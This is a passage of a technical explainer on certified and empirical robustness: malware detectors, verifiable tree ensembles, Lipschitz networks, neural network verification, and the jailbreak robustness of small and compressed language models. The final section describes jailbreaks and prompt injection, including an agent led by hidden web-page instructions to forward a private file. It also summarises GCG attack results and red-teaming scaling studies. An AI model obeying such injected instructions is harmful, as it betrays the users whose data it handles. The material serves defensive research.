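The paper also argues the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitable features. One can create a single feature that is 1 if the robust detector flags a program and 0 if it does not. Because the detector is robust, no permitted transformation can change this feature from 1 to 0. A rule that flags programs when the feature is 1 is monotone and makes the same decisions as the original detector. Restricting a detector to monotone rules therefore loses nothing in principle. But this construction starts from a robust detector, so it does not help engineers find good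 features.

Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features whose values are difficult to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports. They also included signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. They rejected proportions, because an attacker can lower these by adding other content. If 300 of a file's 1,000 readable characters are the letter "e", adding 1,000 other characters reduces the letter's share from 30% to 15%.

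They compared these features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs and tested them on malware from 550 other families. Then they ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. The attacker could see only the detector's output. The table gives selected results in percent.

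| Features | Model | AUC | Programs that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| | Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| | Monotone neural network | 69.0 | 100 |
| EMBER without easily lowered features | Random forest | 95.2 | 100 |
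| | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7 | 100 |

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. A detection rate, by contrast, depends on how many false alarms the user accepts, so two detectors with the same AUC can catch different shares of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Making the model monotone did not help when the features were unsuitable. On EMBER, monotone boosted trees were slightly less robust to the attacks than ordinary ones and had a lower AUC. With the hand-picked features, even ordinary models stopped nearly every attack, and Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise.

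The monotone constraint then reduced the AUC of the boosted trees by 16 points. In the tests, this saved only two more of the 200 programs, but it also provides a guarantee, which the ordinary model lacks, that covers every sequence of permitted transformations, not just eight attacks that ran for a minute each. The guarantee does not cover some changes that an attacker with the source code could make.

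For the last two rows of the table, the team used examples of attacks to identify and remove the features that attackers had lowered. This needs less expert judgment, but the result is reliable only if the examples include everything an attacker can do.

The team's own framework, ERDALT, combines features before passing them to a monotone network. For example, if an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0% and stopped all attacks on 96% of programs. This robustness is empirical. It would be guaranteed only if training covered every possible effect of the attacker's transformations on the features.

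### Checking a single tree and a whole forest

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a feature is at most 10, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. For one tree, a program can prove whether any attack within a budget would change the answer:

1. Start at the first question with the range of values that the attacker could give each feature.
2. Follow every branch that some permitted change could lead to, and keep track of the smallest change needed to get there.
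3. If a leaf with the wrong answer is within the budget, an attack exists. If there is no such leaf, the tree is robust for this input.

The program visits each question at most once, so the time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

Most practical systems combine many trees, and these combinations are much harder to check than a single tree. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote. A feature has the value 11, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction. The first tree gives the wrong answer if the value falls to 10 or below, and the second does so if it rises above 12. The third is correct throughout this range. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but never both at once, so the majority is always right.

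To verify an ensemble of decision trees, a verifier has to work out which attacks on individual trees are compatible, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Later work showed that it remains hard even if each tree has only one split.

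Calzavara and colleagues train forests whose robustness is easy to check. In a "large-spread" forest, if two trees use the same feature, their thresholds for it must differ by more than twice the attacker's budget. With a budget of 2, thresholds of 12 and 17 are acceptable, but 10 and 12 are too close. The attacker can then use each feature against only one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict.

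To check such a forest, the program finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, then combines the smallest of these until they would change the majority vote. Suppose two of three trees are vulnerable, one to a change of 0.06 and the other to a change of 0.08. Since these changes affect different features, the combined l2 change is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. The forest is robust for this input if the l2 budget is below 0.10.

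Large-spread forests are harder to train than ordinary ones. The team first trains an ordinary forest with several times as many trees as the final forest needs, then selects trees one at a time, starting with those whose thresholds conflict least with the trees already chosen. Selection alone did not work because any two trees in the ordinary forests had conflicting thresholds, so the team also moves conflicting thresholds apart at random and discards the tree if this fails.

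### What verifiable trees cost

The team compared ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees on four two-class tasks. The budgets limit l∞ changes, and the clean and certified accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Budget | Clean, ordinary | Clean, large-spread | Certified, ordinary | Certified, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.005 | 98 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
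| Web spam | 0.0002 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 90 |
| | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |

The results are ranges because the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs. On the digits, it left 166 images undecided after ten minutes each, while checking the large-spread forest on the whole test set took 129 seconds.

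Large-spread forests did very well on the two image tasks but lost a lot of clean accuracy on the two security tasks. At the larger budget, the malware detector lost ten points of clean accuracy and gained ten points of certified accuracy, while the spam detector lost nine and gained only one. An ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees matched the large-spread forest's 88% clean accuracy on malware, so the large-spread forest got little benefit from its extra trees.

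The malware result may also overstate the protection in practice. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forest relied more on categorical and other features with widely separated values. A change of 0.015 cannot move such features across a threshold, but an attacker who adds an item to a program can change a feature from 0 to 1.

In boosted ensembles, each tree adds a number to a total score instead of casting a vote. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, found that the large-spread condition allows fast checking of these ensembles under an l∞ budget, but that the problem remains NP-hard under other norms. The l∞ case is easier because changing one feature leaves the full budget available for every other, so the attacker can choose the most damaging change for each tree separately.

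Under other norms, changes aimed at different trees count toward a shared limit. Suppose the total change can be at most 1. Attacking one tree takes a change of 0.6 and shifts the score by 0.5, while attacking either of two other trees takes 0.5 and shifts it by 0.3. The strongest attack leaves too little room for another, but the two weaker ones together shift the score by 0.6. The verifier therefore has to search for the most damaging combination. The team's algorithm for these norms is fast in practice, but its running time is not polynomial in the worst case.

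### Readable models and the kinds of data they suit

A model that people can understand can still be easy to fool. Drebin shows users which features contributed most to each decision, yet two changes reduced its detection rate to 60%. These explanations help analysts judge alerts, but they also show attackers which features to change first. Sparse models are the easiest to explain briefly, and they can also be the easiest to evade with a few changes.

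Non-negative models are a partial exception. Fleshman and colleagues point out that their spam and byte-sequence models gave zero weight to every feature typical of harmless content. The models were therefore sparse, and attackers could not evade them by adding content. Attackers could still remove suspicious features, and a readable list of weights would show them which ones.

Readability helps engineers check a defense. They can look at the features with the largest weights, consider whether an attacker could change them, and correct a weight or drop a feature before deploying the detector. This is much harder with a network that reads raw bytes. The padding problem in MalConv, one such network, was discovered only after some files had evaded detection.

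These models suit tables of named features much better than raw images. Malware authors mostly need to add content while keeping their program working, so a monotone model whose malware score cannot fall when features are added blocks a practical way to evade detection. In an image, an attacker can make any pixel lighter or darker, and neither change is always suspicious. When Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to the final layers of image classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.3% to 91.6%, but they acknowledge that PGD and other strong attacks defeat the method.

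Trees have a similar limitation, because testing a single pixel is useful only if that pixel means the same thing in every image, and a tumour can appear almost anywhere in a scan. The two image tasks in the large-spread experiments used small, centred pictures from two classes and an attack budget of less than four grey levels. A hospital could instead apply a tree or a monotone rule to measurements such as the width of a lesion. But if a neural network takes those measurements from the scan, an attacker can change them by altering the scan.

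## Networks with bounded sensitivity and networks small enough to verify

Monotone rules and decision trees suit tables of named features, so a system that reads scans or camera images usually still needs a neural network. Engineers can obtain guarantees for a network by limiting how fast its scores can change with the input. Each input then has a distance within which no attack can succeed. Engineers can also keep the network small enough for a program to check its behaviour over a whole region of inputs. Networks with limited sensitivity can be large, and the most accurate ones have hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

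### Why layer constants multiply

A network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate, but an upper limit is easy to find. If one layer can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most 2, and the next by a factor of at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. For a network with K layers,

Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

Under the l2 norm, a weight matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value. A ReLU unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it never widens the gap between two inputs.

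The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants grows quickly with depth unless each constant is close to 1. In an ordinary network, it is also usually far above the network's true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. A guarantee based on such a product is correct but too small to be useful. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, almost every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, but it is difficult to build one whose constant is both known and low.

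### The certified radius

Once engineers know the constant L, they can calculate a safe distance for any input from the network's scores:

1. An attacker changes the input by an l2 distance of r. The list of class scores then moves by a distance of at most L · r.
2. To change the answer, the attacker has to bring the top score and a rival's score together. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other equally. If the scores move by a distance of 1, each of the two can change by 0.71, which closes the gap by 1.41, or √2.
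3. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2 · L · r. The answer cannot change while this is smaller than the margin.

This gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71. Researchers often test image classifiers with an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so this radius is about five times the budget, and a margin of 0.2 would be enough. If L were 10, a margin of 1 would give a radius of only 0.07, which would not cover the budget.

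A budget of 36/255 is small. It lets an attacker change a single number in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 numbers by about 0.65 levels each. The usual l∞ budget of 8 levels allows an l2 change about 12 times as large. Even the radius of 0.71 guarantees resistance only to l∞ changes of up to about 3 levels.

The calculation takes a single ordinary run of the network. Randomized smoothing, an alternative method, instead classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

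### Layers that preserve length

The simplest way to limit a layer's sensitivity is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value. If the singular values are 7 and 1, they become 1 and about 0.14. The layer no longer amplifies anything, but it shrinks the part of its input along the weaker direction to a seventh of its size. Several such layers in a row can remove useful evidence along with the attacker's changes, so margins shrink too.

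Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. All their singular values equal 1, so they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. This also makes the product of the layer constants a much closer estimate of the network's true sensitivity.

Ordinary training steps would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, and researchers have tried several remedies. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, but this limits the layer's sensitivity only approximately. Another trains unrestricted numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix with a fixed formula. For a two-by-two matrix, one such formula turns a number a into a rotation by the angle a, so the layer preserves length for any value of a. A third moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another during optimization, which avoids the conversion.

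Because ReLU units discard negative values, many of these networks instead use units that sort their inputs or take absolute values. The attention layers in transformers are a bigger problem because they multiply parts of the input by one another. Multiplying x by itself, for example, gives x², whose slope, 2x, grows without limit as x grows. Researchers have built attention layers with limited sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

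A low constant does not by itself produce large margins, so training has to aim for them. A common loss function is

loss = max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin)

With L = 1 and ε = 0.14, an input with a margin of 0.05 adds about 0.15 to the loss, and an input with a margin above 0.2 adds nothing. Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect of this kind of design with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

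### Certified accuracy on photographs

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for networks of this kind. Its design keeps the network's matrices orthogonal during training and replaces convolutions with a simple operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with two earlier designs, AOL from 2022 and BRONet from 2025. Accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at increasing l2 budgets.

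| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
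| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The best clean accuracy, 92.7%, is 2.5 points below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 with an ordinarily trained wide network. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-holding adversarially trained network had similar clean accuracy and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. That test's l∞ budget of 8 levels allows much larger changes than any in the table, so these figures don't show that the certified network is more robust. The certified network's advantage is that a better attack cannot lower its certified accuracy.

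ImageNet is much harder. The LipNeXt team trained its networks separately for two l2 budgets, 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
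| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Even the largest network has only 57.0% clean accuracy, almost 13 points below the ordinary network that Xu and colleagues used in 2017, and newer unconstrained networks do considerably better. Aiming for the larger budget lowers the two-billion-parameter design's clean accuracy by another 16 points. The protection also covers only small changes. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains about 150,000 numbers, so a budget of 36/255 spread evenly changes each one by less than a tenth of a grey level, and a budget of 1 changes each by about two thirds of a level.

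### How much these networks gain from size

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size on 400 of ImageNet's classes, with a budget of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised its number of parameters from 64 million to 1 billion, its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, then hardly changed with up to 128. Among networks with about a billion parameters, the 32-layer one did best.

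On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding synthetic images fixed it. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so large gains would require many more images.

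In some comparisons, the design matters more than the number of parameters. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, while two older designs with 236 million parameters certified less than 65%. A developer with limited memory can therefore gain a lot from a better-designed small network. But no result here suggests that shrinking a given design makes it more robust. This is consistent with the law of robustness, which implies that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly.

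### Turning a network into linear cases

Formal verification checks a network after training. Proofs about ReLU networks rely on each unit having only two modes: it either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a program fixes the mode of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether any permitted input violates the property being verified.

Verification is hard because the number of combinations can double with each added unit. Ten units can have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, and a unit needs no split if its input has the same sign throughout the region. For example, if a unit's input is 3 and can change by at most 0.5, it stays positive. The number of units whose input can change sign therefore matters more than the total, and it usually grows with the attacker's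 budget. Verification is still NP-complete, as it is for ensembles of decision trees.

Verifiers avoid most of the cases with a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a cautious limit on the network's output over the whole region.
2. If the limit proves the property, stop. If a test input violates it, report that input as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the region, either by fixing the mode of one uncertain unit or by cutting the range of one input in two.
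4. Repeat the process for each part until every part has a proof or the program finds a counterexample.

A tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest limit on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove this. Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives a proof, because on each side one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1.

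Tighter limits can make the split unnecessary. The CROWN method encloses each uncertain unit between straight lines. Here, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the program adds them, the x terms cancel, so the limit is exactly 1. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the real functions accumulate from layer to layer, so the program still has to split some regions.

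### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test of these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype uses 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than any of the image classifiers above.

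In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier and tested it on these networks. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could. Earlier attempts had split units into cases too readily, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that such splits soon make the search grow exponentially.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It first handles only the network's weighted sums and temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, for instance with an input of 2 and an output of 0.5. It then repairs these mismatches and splits a unit into its two modes only when necessary. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this often allows the program to ignore many of the ReLU constraints safely.

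In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for engineers, a typical property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. A proof of this property covers every combination of distance, angles and speeds in the stated ranges, whereas a certified radius covers only the surroundings of one input, so the system has to calculate a new one each time. Region-wide proofs are practical here partly because there are only five inputs and engineers can say in advance what the answer should be. They can't do the same for medical images, because nobody can specify the ranges of 150,000 pixel values that make up every picture of a tumour.

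Because the network has few inputs, the verifier can also split the problem by dividing the input ranges into smaller pieces. The MathWorks example for ACAS Xu does this repeatedly and processes up to 1,000 pieces at a time.

### What current verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu is still part of the annual contest for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which covered 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. In each task, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The table shows how widely the networks varied, with time limits given as averages.

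| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 1.7 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
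| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The organizers considered networks of these sizes worth attempting, but tools did not necessarily solve every task. The number of parameters also doesn't reliably indicate how difficult a task is. In some of the VGG16 tasks, the attacker may change only one pixel, which leaves few units uncertain. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but their attention layers contain operations that cannot be broken down into linear cases.

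A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, says it also won every year from 2021 to 2025. α,β-CROWN improves on CROWN by adjusting the enclosing lines to tighten the limits (the α step) and by using the information from each split in later calculations (the β step). For pure ReLU networks, it can prove or disprove any property given enough time and memory.

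Researchers continue to make verification faster. The Clip-and-Verify method discards the parts of a region that cannot contain a violation. Its developers say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, edited by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), that it more than halved the running time for proofs about the stability of neural network controllers. Davis and colleagues (2026) sped up two verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, by testing possible splits before choosing one.

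Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. This shows how accessible the methods have become, but the verifiers themselves also need checking. The organizers can easily test a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such test for a claim that no counterexample exists, and usually discover that the claim is wrong only if another tool finds one. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proven based on sampling, and its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound proofs. A buyer should therefore ask what kind of guarantee a tool provides.

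The contest also does not measure the networks' certified accuracy. Its CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a simple method could already verify and keeps some with known adversarial versions. A tool's success rate on the remaining images is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would be safe in use.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network can resist every known attack and still be very hard to verify. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds, which may not be the worst possible ones, so it does not solve this problem. Training for verification instead lowers a conservative upper bound on the loss over the whole region around each training example.

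The fastest version, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Suppose these bounds show that the correct class scores between 2 and 3 and its rival between 1 and 2.5. The worst-case margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so training penalizes the network until the intervals no longer overlap. But a score of 2 for the correct class and 2.5 for its rival may never occur on the same input. In that case, training removes useful patterns to prevent an impossible attack, which is one reason clean accuracy falls.

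The transformers in the contest give an idea of the price. Their designers, the α,β-CROWN team, trained them on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks and simplified them so that verifiers would have a chance:

| Transformer | Layers | Training budget (grey levels) | Weight of interval penalty | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 59.78 |
| PGD and interval penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 62.21 |

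Both are more than 30 points below an ordinary large network on the same images, and verifiers in the contest had to prove resistance to changes of just one grey level. The figures don't isolate the accuracy lost to the interval penalty. The network with the penalty was more accurate, but it also had an extra layer and a smaller training budget. Much of the overall loss probably comes from the small size of both networks.

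Simpler arithmetic does not make verification easy either. The contest includes traffic-sign classifiers with weights limited to +1 or −1, which suit cars with little computing power. Two that also kept some ordinary parameters classified 95% to 96% of German signs correctly. One with only binary parameters classified 81.5% correctly, although it also received the smallest images. These networks are compact, but a unit that outputs only +1 or −1 has two modes, like a ReLU unit, so the number of combinations a verifier faces still grows exponentially with the number of units.

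### When rounding undermines a proof

Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, therefore ask that verification tools state such assumptions. Rounding can determine the result when two scores are nearly equal. Earlier contests between verification tools accepted counterexamples that violated the rules slightly, so a tool that proved a property and one that disproved it could both be right. In 2026, the organizers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. They also stopped using a counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong if its output violated the property only when an error of 0.0001 was allowed.

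Certified radii have similar problems. Programs often estimate a layer's largest singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If a program stops early, it underestimates the Lipschitz constant and reports too large a radius. Small errors multiply across layers. If ten layers each have a true constant of 1.05 and a program estimates each as 1, it reports a radius 63% larger than it can guarantee.

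Brau and colleagues describe a serious case in which Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the code of GloRo, a published method for certifying networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but the team found large numbers of adversarial inputs within that distance. LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers and an approximation during training, and restores orthogonality once per pass through the data. Before relying on any certificate, a safety team should recalculate the layer constants for the final weights with a method that cannot underestimate them.

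### Attacks and errors outside the proof

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network confidently misses a tumour, a large certified radius only means that small changes to the scan will not correct the mistake. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and certified as stable, but a hospital cannot calculate it for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

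The guarantee also covers only changes within the stated budget. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an l2 change of 1.73, or about 12 times the budget of 36/255. A sticker that covers 100 pixels of a road sign can cause a change of up to 17. Rotating an image or shifting it slightly can also produce a large l2 change, even though a person sees the same object. Adding or removing a tumour, as in the mammogram experiment, changes the image by far more than any of these radii.

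Verification does not protect against attacks on sensors, because the proof covers only how the network responds to the numbers it receives. An attacker who makes a nearby aircraft appear far away does not need to find a weakness in an ACAS Xu network, because the proven property guarantees that the network will advise "clear of conflict" for the false distance. Engineers have to protect the sensor itself or compare it with an independent one.

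A correct advisory at one moment also does not guarantee a safe flight, since each manoeuvre changes the inputs for the next decision. In a 2026 report on ARCH-COMP, a sister competition, Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP mainly tests networks on their own. ARCH-COMP covers the whole loop of a network and the aircraft or other system it controls.

Finally, someone has to choose the property to verify. A network can pass the "clear of conflict" test for distant aircraft and still advise a turn in the wrong direction at close range. If the property sets the safe distance too low, the verifier will approve dangerous advice because it meets the specification. Pilots and other specialists need to review the ranges and required answers before verification begins, and engineers should test the regions that no property covers.

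## Smaller and compressed language models

Certified radii and formal verification both assume a limit on how far an attacker can change the numbers in an input. Text has no agreed limit of this kind, so researchers studying language models mostly measure how often attacks succeed. These measurements give little reason to choose a smaller language model as a defense. Size has no consistent effect on robustness in models without adversarial training, and small chat models are often easier to manipulate than large ones. Mild compression usually changes little, while heavy compression tends to weaken a model's refusals.

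### What counts as an attack on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot raise a token by 0.01, so FGSM and PGD do not work directly. A white-box attacker can still use gradients to help decide which swaps to try, as the GCG attack does.

Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Replacing "now" with "not" in "the patient is now stable" changes one letter and reverses the meaning, while adding a line of gibberish to the end of an email leaves its meaning the same for a human reader. Testers usually limit how many tokens an attacker may add or how many attempts the attacker gets.

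Attacks on language models also often cause different harm from attacks on classifiers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page. An agent, which is a model that can use tools such as email or a browser, may then forward a private file. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but judging whether a reply is harmful usually takes a person or another model.

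### Size without a defense

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers so that every attack had a clear outcome. They used ten sizes of Pythia model, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam (Spam), telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), checking whether two strings match (PasswordMatch) and comparing the lengths of two words (WordLength). The GCG attack could add ten tokens to each input.

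On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on IMDB but not on Spam.

### The cost of defending each size

Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

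Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the team's public data to measure how this cost depends on size, and registered the method before examining the results. The analysis covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The cost is the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until GCG succeeds on at most 10% of test inputs. The model also had to meet this target at the next check and keep its clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. Canale fitted the formula

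defense compute = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. With α = 1, a model ten times as large would need ten times the computation.

| Task | Sizes used | Exponent α | 95% interval | Extra compute for a model 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
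| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

Defense compute grows with model size, but more slowly than the original training compute, which for Pythia is proportional to model size N. On Spam, the defense uses about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Canale concludes that scaling helps in this relative sense on the first three tasks. The result for WordLength is inconclusive because its interval is too wide after correcting for multiple analyses.

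A developer considering a smaller model may care more about the total computation required. By the Spam formula, a classifier a tenth of the size needs about a quarter of the computation to reach the same target, but about 2.6 times as many training examples.

The exponents are uncertain because the training procedure varied with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which Canale thinks probably inflated the cost for small models. If so, the true exponents are higher. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but their Spam exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The training method also mattered, since no model of any size met the target after training against random tokens, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% of the time.

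Adversarial training may also give small models narrower protection. In all of this training, the attacker's text came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90% of the way through, large Spam classifiers kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. With the text at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size. In image models, too, extra size helped most when combined with adversarial training.

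### Chat models and agents

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and small models often learn this less well. In Howe and colleagues' tests, larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently harder to jailbreak. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average vulnerability of 78% for models with 150 million parameters, 70% for 300 million and 49% for 1 billion.

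Other results suggest that training matters more than size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found no significant correlation between size and attack success for plain harmful requests or human-written jailbreaks. Attack success was lower for models trained on more text, with correlations of about −0.5. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family to one attack that exploits a model's reasoning, by about 8 to 12 points on average.

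The attacker's ability matters as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) had language models attack one another and related success to both models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The typical relationship was

logit(attack success) = 1.73 · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). An attacker that scores 80% would succeed about 31% of the time against a target that also scores 80%, and about 83% of the time against one that scores 50%. A developer who switches to a less capable model therefore gives the same attacker a larger advantage, at least for attacks of this kind.

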